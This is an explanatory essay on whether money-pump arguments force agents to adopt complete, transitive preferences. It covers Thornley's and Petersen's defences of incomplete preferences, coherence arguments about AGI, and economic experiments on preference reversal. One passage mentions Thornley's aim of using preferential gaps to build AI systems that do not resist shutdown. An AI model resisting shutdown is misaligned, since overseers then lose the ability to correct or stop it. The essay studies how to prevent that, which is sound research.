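Steven Byrnes, whom the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* features on AI modelled on the brain, suggested an answer in a comment on Grace's puzzle. He thinks that people can't hold a whole future situation in mind, so they compare options by whichever features stand out. This makes circular preferences quite natural. His example, loosely based on one in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, is a choice of prizes:

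- (A) five lovely plates;
- (B) five lovely plates and ten ugly ones;
- (C) five plates that are just OK.

Someone might pick B over A because B has more plates, C over B because C's plates are nicer on average, and A over C for the same reason. Another reader objected that nobody should prefer C to B, since B contains five lovely plates. Byrnes replied that if the plates in B were all one design, mixed together and mostly chipped, many people would judge the set as a whole and not think of throwing ten away. He acknowledges that nobody has run this exact experiment.

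If a dealer charges this person 25 cents for each swap, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, Byrnes expects them to realize quickly that they are losing money, because they will also compare their current situation with the one three swaps ago. They have the same five plates and 75 cents less.

This is a good answer to Grace. The two situations differ only in money, so the person's conflicting tastes in plates don't affect the comparison. It doesn't require transitivity either, because it is a single comparison. The agent with the apple can make the same kind of comparison. If it pays $2 for an apple and then sells the apple for $1, it can see that it had $2 and now has $1, and it prefers $2.

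Byrnes adds that people can want their preferences not to work against each other. Someone who notices that two of their desires conflict, and stops them from interfering with each other, can often satisfy both better. Because this usually helps, it becomes a habit, and over time people develop many such habits for different situations. Byrnes compares these habits to traders who make a market more consistent by profiting from price differences.

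This is a hypothesis about human minds, and it might not apply to an agent with a different design. The agent has to remember where it started and think to make the comparison. If the three swaps happened years apart, even a person might never notice. Some agents, like the traveller who paid to fly to Paris and back, also care about more than where they end up.

AI Impacts suggests that an agent that became coherent would probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. A creature that doesn't care whether it buys red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This seems right, but it is a guess about how agents change and doesn't follow from any coherence argument.

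Byrnes's comparison gives the person a much better reason to stop swapping plates in circles than to change their tastes. They could keep all three preferences and refuse to make more than two swaps a day.

### Avoiding the loss without changing the preferences

Thornley has developed this possibility for agents with preferential gaps. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar would not create one. Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar less A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between either of them and B.

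A dealer offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997. The agent may accept the first swap because it doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. It then has the same egg and a dollar less. Making both swaps is a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

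But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

| First choice | Second choice | Ends with | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the egg | – | A | Yes |
| Takes the album | Keeps the album | B | Yes |
| Takes the album | Takes the egg back, a dollar down | A-minus | No, because it turned down A |

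The agent escapes the loss and still has no preference between the egg and the album. Thornley claims that the policy protects such agents against every money pump for completeness and never makes them act against a preference. His claim assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know in advance which trades are coming, and that they can work out what they would do later and take it into account now.

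To see why they never have to act against a preference, suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and another option, C. The policy could force the agent to act against a preference only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent liked C less than B. But by transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

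An agent may still lose the dollar if it doesn't know which trades are coming or can't reason about them. Thornley thinks we could then blame the loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning, without faulting its preferences.

The policy is less comfortable for the fruit trader, whose strict preferences are circular. She swaps her apple for a quince, and the dealer then offers her a pear. She prefers the pear to the quince, but she has already given up an apple, which she prefers to the pear, so under the policy she must refuse. She ends up with a quince and nine cents, which is a good result, but she has to refuse a fruit she would rather have. Every later offer of a pear would put her in the same position. This gives her some incentive to revise her tastes, whereas the owner of the egg has none.

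Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. At its second choice, the agent can have the album or A-minus, and neither is better than the other. He thinks the agent should no longer care that it could once have had A, and his own money pumps rely on the same assumption. He also points out that avoiding money pumps can't be the whole justification for the policy, because an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences.

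That last point is correct, but if the policy and complete preferences both prevent the loss, the loss gives the agent no reason to choose complete preferences over the policy. Gustafsson can still argue that the policy is irrational, since he offers separate grounds for his assumption about choice. But a forecast of whether the agent will change doesn't depend on whether he is right. An agent whose policy keeps its money safe will not lose money for being irrational, so it needs some other reason to change.

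Completeness matters here because money pumps for transitivity also tend to assume it. In reply to Thornley, Shah offered a small theorem to show how much one can still prove. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two situations, positive if it would pay to move and negative if someone would have to pay it. Suppose also that no dealer can profit from taking the agent on a round trip. If the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to go from C back to A, because otherwise the three moves would form a money pump.

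Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences. As Shah acknowledged, the theorem also assumes completeness, by giving the agent a price for every move. The two ended up agreeing on most of the substance. Shah thought Thornley's point about completeness was basically the same as his own older point, that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all.

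### Gaining by filling the gaps

John Wentworth, an AI researcher, once argued that agents with incomplete preferences could be safe from exploitation. He later changed his mind and argued, with David Lorell, that such agents could do better by their own standards if they committed to more complete preferences.

Their example is a pair of diners, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John would block a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would block one from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

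Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each party gives up one veto. Suppose John and David eat together on 100 evenings. On 20 of them they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would lose anchovy far more often than he gained it. So John gives up his veto for certain, while David has a one-in-four chance of giving up his, decided by a random draw when they sign.

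| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total utility | David's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| Contract with the draw (average) | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

On average, the contract with the draw leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both diners gain. The gain isn't guaranteed, because if the draw lets David keep his veto, they eat anchovy every evening and John's total is only 100. Whatever the result of the draw, they now accept or refuse each of these swaps as a single agent with complete preferences would. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to keep making these commitments until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

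Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. For example, the two diners need similar beliefs about which swaps are coming, and their bargaining must not break down. The diners also have to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This would be odd in a single agent, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that it makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process fixes the preferences of an agent that doesn't plan ahead.

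Thornley replies that missed gains put little pressure on an agent to change its preferences. Suppose swapping the egg for the album would lead to an offer of a better egg. If the agent can foresee this, it can plan to make both swaps without changing its preferences. If it can't, it won't know it has missed anything, so it will have no reason to change its preferences. Similarly, someone who fails to buy a winning lottery ticket doesn't usually conclude that their preferences were flawed.

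Wentworth answered that real agents may often know that better offers sometimes turn up, but not which ones they will get. Thornley thought this changed little, because an agent could then plan using the probabilities of different offers. Wentworth's point is still a fair criticism of examples with only two or three choices, which leave out most of the trades a real agent might encounter.

Committing to a preference may not even reduce the chance of missing a gain. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between A and B, and chooses A with probability *p*. Half the time, taking B would have led to an offer of something better than A, and the other half, taking A would have led to something better than B. The probability that the agent misses an improvement is:

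0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

This is the same for every value of *p*, so always choosing A or always choosing B would not help. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% instead, the chance of a miss is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which the agent can reduce to 40% by always choosing B. To reduce it further, the agent would have to look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated strategies without filling its gaps.

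It is sometimes unclear whether an agent with preferential gaps has missed a gain at all. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then puts a dollar in the left-hand box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, because a dollar doesn't settle the choice between an egg and an album. But the left-hand box offers the same chance of each item as the other box, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the left-hand box in cases like this. The rival principle allows the agent to take either box, since neither is sure to give it something it likes less.

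An agent can follow the stricter principle and still have no preference between eggs and albums. So this dispute is about how much preferential gaps affect an agent's choices under uncertainty, and it gives the agent no reason to fill those gaps.

### A formal defence of incomplete preferences

Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. This plan would fail if capable systems always filled in their gaps. Sami Petersen responded to Wentworth and Lorell with *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of proofs meant to show that capable systems need not fill in their gaps.

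Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences compel from those they only permit. The fruit trader strictly prefers every swap, so her losses are compelled, at least while she is short-sighted, whereas the loss of a dollar on the egg is only permitted. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is safe from both kinds of loss.

The proofs assume that the agent's preferences never form a circle containing a strict preference, even if every other link is indifference. This condition is weaker than transitivity and allows gaps, but it excludes the fruit trader. It also excludes Grace's agent, which is indifferent between $1 and an apple and between an apple and $2, but strictly prefers $2 to $1.

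Grace's agent would satisfy the condition if it had a preferential gap between an apple and any amount from $1 to $2. It might pay $2 for an apple, but under Thornley's policy it would then refuse to sell the apple for $1, because it had given up $2 and prefers $2 to $1. So an agent whose valuations are merely vague can avoid the losses open to an agent with two exact, conflicting valuations.

With known trades, an agent that satisfies the condition can avoid compelled losses even if it never looks ahead. To avoid other losses, it needs a rule for choosing between the plans its preferences allow. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses a plan that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. The rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose an option it likes less than another available one.

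Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and plans ahead avoids both kinds of loss. In one version, the agent picks an acceptable plan at each point and reconsiders as it goes. This works under uncertainty as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. In another version, the agent reasons backwards from the end, and the result holds without that condition. The rule is still necessary, because agents that reason backwards without it can end up with a dominated outcome.

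These results show that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. But if an agent always has to take into account the options it has turned down, its past choices could gradually settle its future ones, until it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But that doesn't mean it prefers hay, since it could equally well have set off towards the water.

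Petersen also considers an agent that may face options it had never thought of. Its preferences don't become more complete, even in effect, unless new options appear. Even then, the number of options it can't compare with one another permanently limits how complete its preferences can become in effect.

One critic objected that the mule example just moves the trammelling to the beginning, since the agent chooses a whole plan at the start and afterwards acts like an agent with complete preferences. This objection is reasonable if we see only one series of choices, because some utility function will fit it, but it is less convincing if we can watch the agent over many choices. Thornley gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for a slightly improved B. If we offered such trades repeatedly and took the agent's choices at face value,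 they would be good evidence of a preferential gap.

Another critic argued that anyone able to build an agent that follows Petersen's rule could build an equally capable one with complete preferences, and that doing so would often be simpler. That may be true, but it concerns the designer's convenience. An agent that already has gaps in its preferences and a working policy loses nothing by keeping them.

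An agent with incomplete preferences loses nothing by filling the gaps, and Thornley admits that this is a serious problem for his proposal. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to protect that preference, because without it the agent might choose B. An agent with no preference between A and B has no such reason. If it came to prefer A, it would always choose A, and by its present standards there is nothing wrong with that. The losses don't give such an agent a reason to complete its preferences, but it may also have no reason to resist if something else leads it to complete them.

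### Whether capable systems will avoid exploitation

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to act as though it maximised expected utility. Bales uses "AGI" to mean AI with roughly human cognitive abilities or better. The case has two main premises. The first is that for each of the four axioms, some series of trades would lead any agent who violated it to a guaranteed loss. The second is that AGI will not be open to such exploitation. Bales adds a third, that knowing a system maximises expected utility would help us predict what it will do, since otherwise the conclusion would be of little use.

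He thinks the argument fails, most clearly because nobody has found such a series of trades for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always choose B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Given one further assumption about its preferences, it will pay the same fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid that chance whether it is 10%, 0.01% or smaller.

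If this agent faced a thousand tiny risks a day, it would spend 1,000 pennies a day to avoid them. Each penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent considers worth the price. So although many people would think the spending foolish, the agent hasn't lost something for nothing and has no reason to regret the purchase.

Bales considers whether AGI might avoid this near-exploitation too, which would repair the argument, but he is sceptical. He is more favourable than Thornley to the traditional argument for completeness. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how AGI behaves. He takes Thornley to be asking instead whether AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales treats a preference as just a disposition to choose, and for his purpose it doesn't matter whether the system contains anything resembling a utility function.

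The premise that AGI will avoid exploitation depends on how people build it. Developers will probably work hard to make their systems competent, and a system is incompetent to the extent that it can be exploited, so their work should remove the problem. This is plausible for losses that interfere with what a system does. If a supplier could get a purchasing system to pay for a series of trades that left it with what it started with, the system would soon cost its owner money, and someone would fix it.

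But the theorem applies only if no possible series of trades would exploit the system, including trades that nobody will ever offer it. Competence gives us reason to expect only that the system will seldom lose much in the situations it actually meets. It could do this by having coherent preferences, but also by remembering what it has turned down, refusing trades from strangers, or asking its owner before it spends more than a certain amount. Some of these safeguards would take less work than finding and removing every inconsistency. A system that relied on them could become very hard to exploit in practice while its preferences remained as circular as the fruit trader's.

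## What people learn when inconsistency costs them money

Economists have run money pumps on real people to see whether losing money makes them more consistent. They didn't teach the participants any axioms or give them arguments. Most of these experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

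### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews this research, starting with a pair of bets that several experimenters have used:

- Safer bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- Riskier bet: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

People first say which of two bets they would rather play, and then put a price on each separately. The safer bet pays $3.86 on average and the riskier one $3.85. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

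Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, were the first to report that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment with imaginary money, 42.5% of all choices showed this pattern and only 3.1% showed the opposite. In another, where people played for real money, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds, but do not adjust far enough. This would inflate the price of a bet with a $16 prize much more than that of a bet that nearly always pays $4. They later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

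Sellers often ask for more than they would accept, which could explain some high prices. To discourage this, experimenters usually ask people for the lowest price they would take for a bet, then make a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered; otherwise, they keep it and play it. Someone who asks $5 for a bet worth $3 to them gains nothing by overstating the price, and misses a good sale if the offer is $4.

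Many economists thought the psychologists had made some mistake. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work, but found the same pattern. When participants received a fixed $7, 56% of their choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices they gave the bets. When participants played or sold the bets for real money, 70% of those choices did.

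Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. If these prices express their preferences, they like the safer bet as much as $3 and the riskier bet as much as $5. They prefer $5 to $3 but the safer bet to the riskier one, so their preferences form a circle like the fruit trader's. But people may also weigh the same bet differently when they price it than when they choose.

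Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by picking an amount of money between the two prices, such as $4 here, and asking people to choose between it and each bet. Someone with circular preferences would choose the riskier bet over $4, and $4 over the safer bet. In 620 cases of preference reversal, only 10% of the answers were circular in this way. In 65.5%, people took the money over either bet, even though they had priced the riskier bet above that amount. So most people who reverse their preferences probably overprice the riskier bet, at least by the standard of their own choices, rather than having circular preferences.

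### Trading on the difference

A dealer can exploit the reversal either way. Suppose the person who priced the bets at $3 and $5 has $7 and has agreed to trade according to their answers.

| Trade | Bet held afterwards | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $7 |
| Buys the riskier bet for $5 | riskier | $2 |
| Swaps it for the safer bet, which they prefer | safer | $2 |
| Sells the safer bet for $3 | none | $5 |

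The dealer's profit is the difference between the two prices, here $2. But someone who asks at least $5 for the riskier bet might refuse to buy it for $5, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, actually ran this money pump. Their participants chose from six pairs of bets and priced all twelve bets, and later repeated both tasks. One group knew that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers, but nobody told them about the money pump. After the first run, the experimenter went once through the three trades for every pair on which a participant had reversed. The other group did the same tasks without the trades. To address the objection about buying and selling prices, Berg and colleagues also tried a different way of asking for prices, and got basically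 the same results. Braga gives the averages for both methods together.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average gap between prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third among people who had lost money to the pump, and by about a ninth among the others. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone exploits them. This is probably true, but the pumped group started with more reversals, perhaps by chance, and the two groups ended with almost the same number. The gaps between prices also shrank in both groups. Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap gives the amount a dealer could have taken from each person. In the pumped group, this amount fell from roughly $7.90 after the first run to $2.80 after the second.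 In the other group, it fell from about $9.10 to $5.70. So practice alone removed over a third of the possible loss, and practice with the pump removed almost two thirds.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got a much stronger effect by removing almost everything from the experiment except the money pump. They showed 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and asked which bet they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. If the answers conflicted, the person went through the three losing trades and then answered again about the same pair, repeating this until the answers agreed.

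On the first pair, 29 people reversed. They needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to become consistent. Only five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. From Braga's account of the results, we can also work out how people's earlier losses were related to their later answers:

| | Had already lost money to the pump | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed on the first pair | – | 29 of 83 |
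| Reversed on the second pair | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Reversed on the third pair | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, the people who had lost money were more consistent than the rest, even though they were the ones who had answered inconsistently earlier. The numbers are small, but people seem to have learned more from losing money than from just answering the questions.

However, Chu and Chu's participants never played any of the bets. They could lose money only by giving answers that did not match, so it made no difference to them whether the answers were true. Someone who had no idea what the riskier bet was worth could have avoided losing money by naming a low price for whichever bet they had not chosen. The experiment shows that people quickly learn to escape an obvious trap, but it shows little about what they wanted.

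### Whether preferences or prices changed

The person who lost $2 could become consistent by cutting the price of the riskier bet to below $3, raising the price of the safer one above $5, or deciding to prefer the riskier bet. Only the last changes which bet they would choose. Outside a laboratory, they could also keep all their answers and stop trading. Both experiments made people trade on whatever they said, so we cannot tell how many would have refused to trade.

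Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. This fits Tversky and colleagues' finding that the inconsistency usually comes from people pricing the riskier bet too high relative to their other answers. The losses seem mainly to have corrected those prices, not changed people's choices between the bets. If so, most of these people had no circular preferences like the fruit trader's to reform.

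Cherry and colleagues also found that people stayed consistent without market discipline, even when the choices were hypothetical and when the lotteries were about the environment instead of money. This is better evidence of learning than anything in Chu and Chu's experiment, because people who were only afraid of the dealer could have gone back to their old prices. Still, people may have learned only to name lower prices for long shots. That would make them more consistent in all of these settings, but it wouldn't help someone whose preferences among fruits are circular.

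Some evidence also suggests that people's preferences were stable all along and that their answers contained random errors. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's decisions and found that those leading to reversals took significantly longer. They attribute the results to a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing. If someone barely prefers the safer bet, a small pricing error can make their prices contradict their choice.

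Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed data from earlier experiments and concluded that incentives have a clear effect. When people had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model with stable preferences and random errors explained their behaviour as well as any model could. This can be consistent with Grether and Plott's finding that real money did not reduce reversals. Random errors produce reversals in both directions, so a person can keep reversing while the overall pattern becomes easier to explain by error.

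People may become more consistent just from seeing how bets turn out, even with no money at stake. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, stable preferences with random errors cannot explain people's answers about hypothetical gambles. When the experimenters played out the gambles without paying anyone, people's answers changed enough that this explanation could no longer be ruled out. The suggested reason is that people can keep score.

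### Prices that follow the market

Markets give people this kind of feedback without a dealer who exploits them. James Cox and Grether compared several ways of pricing bets in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996). In a sealed-bid auction, five people each owned a bet and wrote down the price they wanted for it. The person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played theirs. In another auction, a clock lowered the price until all but one person had dropped out. A third group priced the bets by the random-offer method. Everyone priced each of two bets five times in a row and then chose between them.

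This table shows how often people's prices conflicted with their choice when they had real money at stake.

| | Chose safer bet: first price | Chose safer bet: fifth price | Chose riskier bet: first price | Chose riskier bet: fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid auction | 75% | 28% | 8% | 33% |
| Falling-price auction | 62% | 31% | 73% | 64% |
| Random offers | 73% | 40% | 11% | 0% |

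In the sealed-bid auction, the first prices conflicted with 29 of the 60 choices and the fifth prices with 18. The familiar pattern disappeared, but a dealer could still have exploited almost a third of the choices, and many of the remaining conflicts went in the opposite direction. In the falling-price auction, people who chose the riskier bet were also the more inconsistent group at the end, though only 11 choices were for that bet.

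The optimistic explanation is Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis", that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to act on them. The auction results give this some support. Four out of five people in each auction played their bets and saw the outcome. The size of the possible loss affected people's later prices but not their first ones. They may have learned that losing $1.50 bothered them more than they had expected.

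However, Cox and Grether also found that people tended to bid close to the last market price. Suppose five owners of the riskier bet ask for $3.50, $4, $6, $7 and $9. If the market price is $4 and the others move towards it, the average asking price falls sharply. Owners of the safer bet usually ask for similar amounts, such as $3.30 to $3.70, so their prices hardly move. The two sets of prices get closer and reversals become less common, even if nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

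Braga proposed to test this by comparing the usual auction with one that used the second-highest price, which in this example would be $7. If trading in markets helps people discover what they want, reversals should decline under both rules. If people just follow the market, reversals should persist or become more common under the new rule, because the high price would raise bids for the riskier bet. In later experiments with repeated markets, experience removed some anomalies and created new ones. The same process can thus make people's prices more consistent with their choices in one market and less consistent in a market with different rules.

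Experience outside the laboratory may also make people more consistent. The economist Peter Bohm offered finance students and bank employees 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months or 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. In a group of 32 students who bid real money, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher, and 18% of those who chose the later payment made the opposite reversal. These participants knew about finance and had money at stake, so we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

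### What inconsistency costs a grocery shopper

People seldom meet an experimenter ready to exploit every conflict in their answers. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used households' supermarket purchases as prices changed to estimate how much people could lose in ordinary life. They used the thin notion of preference, on which a shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost less reveals that they prefer the first.

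Imagine a shopper who buys only apples and pears:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 5 apples, 6 pears | $17 | $16 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 6 apples, 5 pears | $17 | $16 |

Each week, the shopper could have saved a dollar by buying the other week's basket, so the two purchases reveal opposite preferences between the baskets. A trader who knew the prices and the shopper's choices in advance could buy each basket in the week it cost $16 and sell it to the shopper in the week it cost $17, making $2 in all.

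The money-pump index is this profit as a share of what the shopper spent. If *x* is the basket bought at prices *p*, and *x*′ the one bought at prices *p*′, the index is:

[*p*·(*x* − *x*′) + *p*′·(*x*′ − *x*)] / (*p*·*x* + *p*′·*x*′)

Here *p*·*x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. The shopper's index is [(17 − 16) + (17 − 16)] / (17 + 17), or about 5.9%. For longer cycles of baskets, we add the differences in the same way.

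The formula can also give a positive number for a consistent shopper. Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each one week, and the shopper buys one of each. The next week both prices double, but the shopper has had a large pay rise and buys ten of each. A trader who had stocked up in the first week would profit from the price rise. The shopper was not inconsistent, though, because they could not have afforded ten of each the week before. Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the formula only to purchases that reveal contradictory preferences. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a notion of utility maximisation, and explains in what sense the amount of money pumped measures a departure from each.

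Echenique and colleagues used checkout records from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They added up each household's food purchases over four-week periods and compared every pair of periods. For 395 households, at least one pair revealed contradictory preferences. But the average index for these contradictions was only about 6%, almost the same as for the imaginary shopper. They put this at about $12.80, based on average monthly food spending of $213.

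A typical household was not losing $12.80 every month. Households with contradictions averaged about three in two years, out of 325 possible pairs of periods. Each pair covers about $426 of spending, and 6% of that is about $26, so three pairs come to less than $80. Even a trader who exploited all of them would have made only about $3 a month per household. The trader would also have needed to know months in advance what each family was going to buy, and to store goods such as ice cream until then.

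Even these small amounts may exaggerate the inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they allowed for price errors about as large as the typical coupon discount, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was perfectly rational. Their test tends to miss real violations, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large to reject rationality in even about 5% of cases.

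They also considered whether people's tastes had changed, for example because they wanted more ice cream in summer. Contradictions between summer and winter were no worse than those between winter and spring, so changing tastes don't seem to explain the results. When they simulated households that divided their money among the foods at random, only three or four out of 494 made contradictory purchases. The number of contradictions is therefore a poor guide to how irrational a household is.

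Most of these families would save so little by making their food purchases consistent that it would hardly be worth spending an evening studying old receipts. This might not be true of decisions about pensions or houses, where much more money is at stake and people have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

### Consistency and wealth

If inconsistency makes people lose money, we might expect inconsistent people to be poorer. Echenique and colleagues found that lower-income households had higher money-pump indices. Older and less educated households did too, but these differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Smaller households also had higher indices than larger ones, which we wouldn't expect from the idea that inconsistency causes poverty.

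The economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman studied the question in a large experiment with Dutch households, published in 2014 as "Who Is (More) Rational?". They measured consistency by Afriat's efficiency index, which is roughly the share of a person's budget that remains after we write off just enough as waste to remove the contradictions in their choices. The imaginary fruit shopper would score 16/17, or about 94%, because ignoring one dollar in seventeen removes the contradiction. They found that people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth.

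This difference is far too large to come from contradictions in grocery shopping. A household that lost $3 a month for forty years would lose $1,440, not counting interest. If inconsistency makes people poorer, it must do so mainly through larger decisions, such as how much to save or which loan to take. The experiment did not show people losing money by making those decisions inconsistently.

Another trait, such as skill with numbers, could lead people both to answer an experimenter's questions consistently and to earn more. Wealth could also improve consistency, because people with fewer money worries may have more time and attention for each choice. And perfectly consistent people can still manage money badly. Someone who always prefers to spend everything on the day it arrives could not be money-pumped by a dealer, but would have no savings.

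To tell cause from effect, researchers need to change one thing and see what happens to the other. People who choose to trade may already be more consistent, so List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, gave market experience to some of the more than 380 children and teenagers they studied, and tested how consistent the participants' choices were. To test whether consistency affects wealth, researchers would have to make some people more consistent and follow their finances for years, without teaching them anything else about money. That would be difficult, because almost any lesson in consistent choice also teaches people to pay attention to prices.

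## Competition, markets and natural selection

A population can become more coherent even if none of its members learns anything. If incoherent members keep losing resources, their share of the total shrinks, and coherent members have a growing influence on what happens. Grace expected this process to work much like self-reform, but said she hadn't thought it through. One difference is that self-reform requires an agent to notice its losses, and this process doesn't.

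### A small loss, repeated

Suppose a town has two groups of fruit traders, each with half of the town's money. One group ranks the fruits consistently and the other has circular tastes. Everyone's business grows at the same rate, but dealers take a fraction *c* of the circular traders' wealth each year. After *t* years, the circular traders' share of the town's money is:

(1 − *c*)ᵗ / [1 + (1 − *c*)ᵗ]

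| Yearly loss | Share after 100 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.8% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 48.8% | 37.8% |
| 1%, but with thriftier circular traders | 72.6% | 99.2% | almost 100% |

If the circular traders lose 1% a year, their share nearly disappears within 500 years, though they still want quinces as much as before. If they lose 0.01% a year, even 5,000 years is too short for their share to nearly disappear.

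In the last row, the circular traders also spend less on themselves, which multiplies their wealth by an extra 1.02 each year. They still lose 1% to the dealers, but end up with nearly all the money. The outcome depends on everything the traders do, so an ordinary difference in saving can easily outweigh a small difference in coherence. The households in the grocery study could have lost at most about $3 a month, and families often differ by far more than that in how much they save.

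The arithmetic also depends on money staying with people who have the same tastes. If the traders' children inherit the money but pick up their tastes at random, the dealers have no lasting effect on how common circular tastes are.

*Agency and Coherence*, a speculative blog post, applies the same idea to replicators, simple self-copying things with random reflexes. Some replicators act in cycles, turning one situation into a second, the second into a third and the third back into the first. Others never go in circles, so they reach helpful situations more often and leave more copies. At first, the incoherent replicators lose only when their surroundings happen to trigger the cycle. Once coherent agents appear, they can trigger it deliberately and live off what they gain, which makes incoherence a much greater disadvantage.

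One reader of the post replied that coherence must also take few resources. A coherent agent might race a slightly faster rival that slips on 1% of its steps and loses if it slips at all. The rival gets through *n* steps without a slip with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is above one half for up to 68 steps, so the rival usually wins races that short and usually loses longer ones. The reader added that this calculation no longer applies once coherent agents can exploit the slips.

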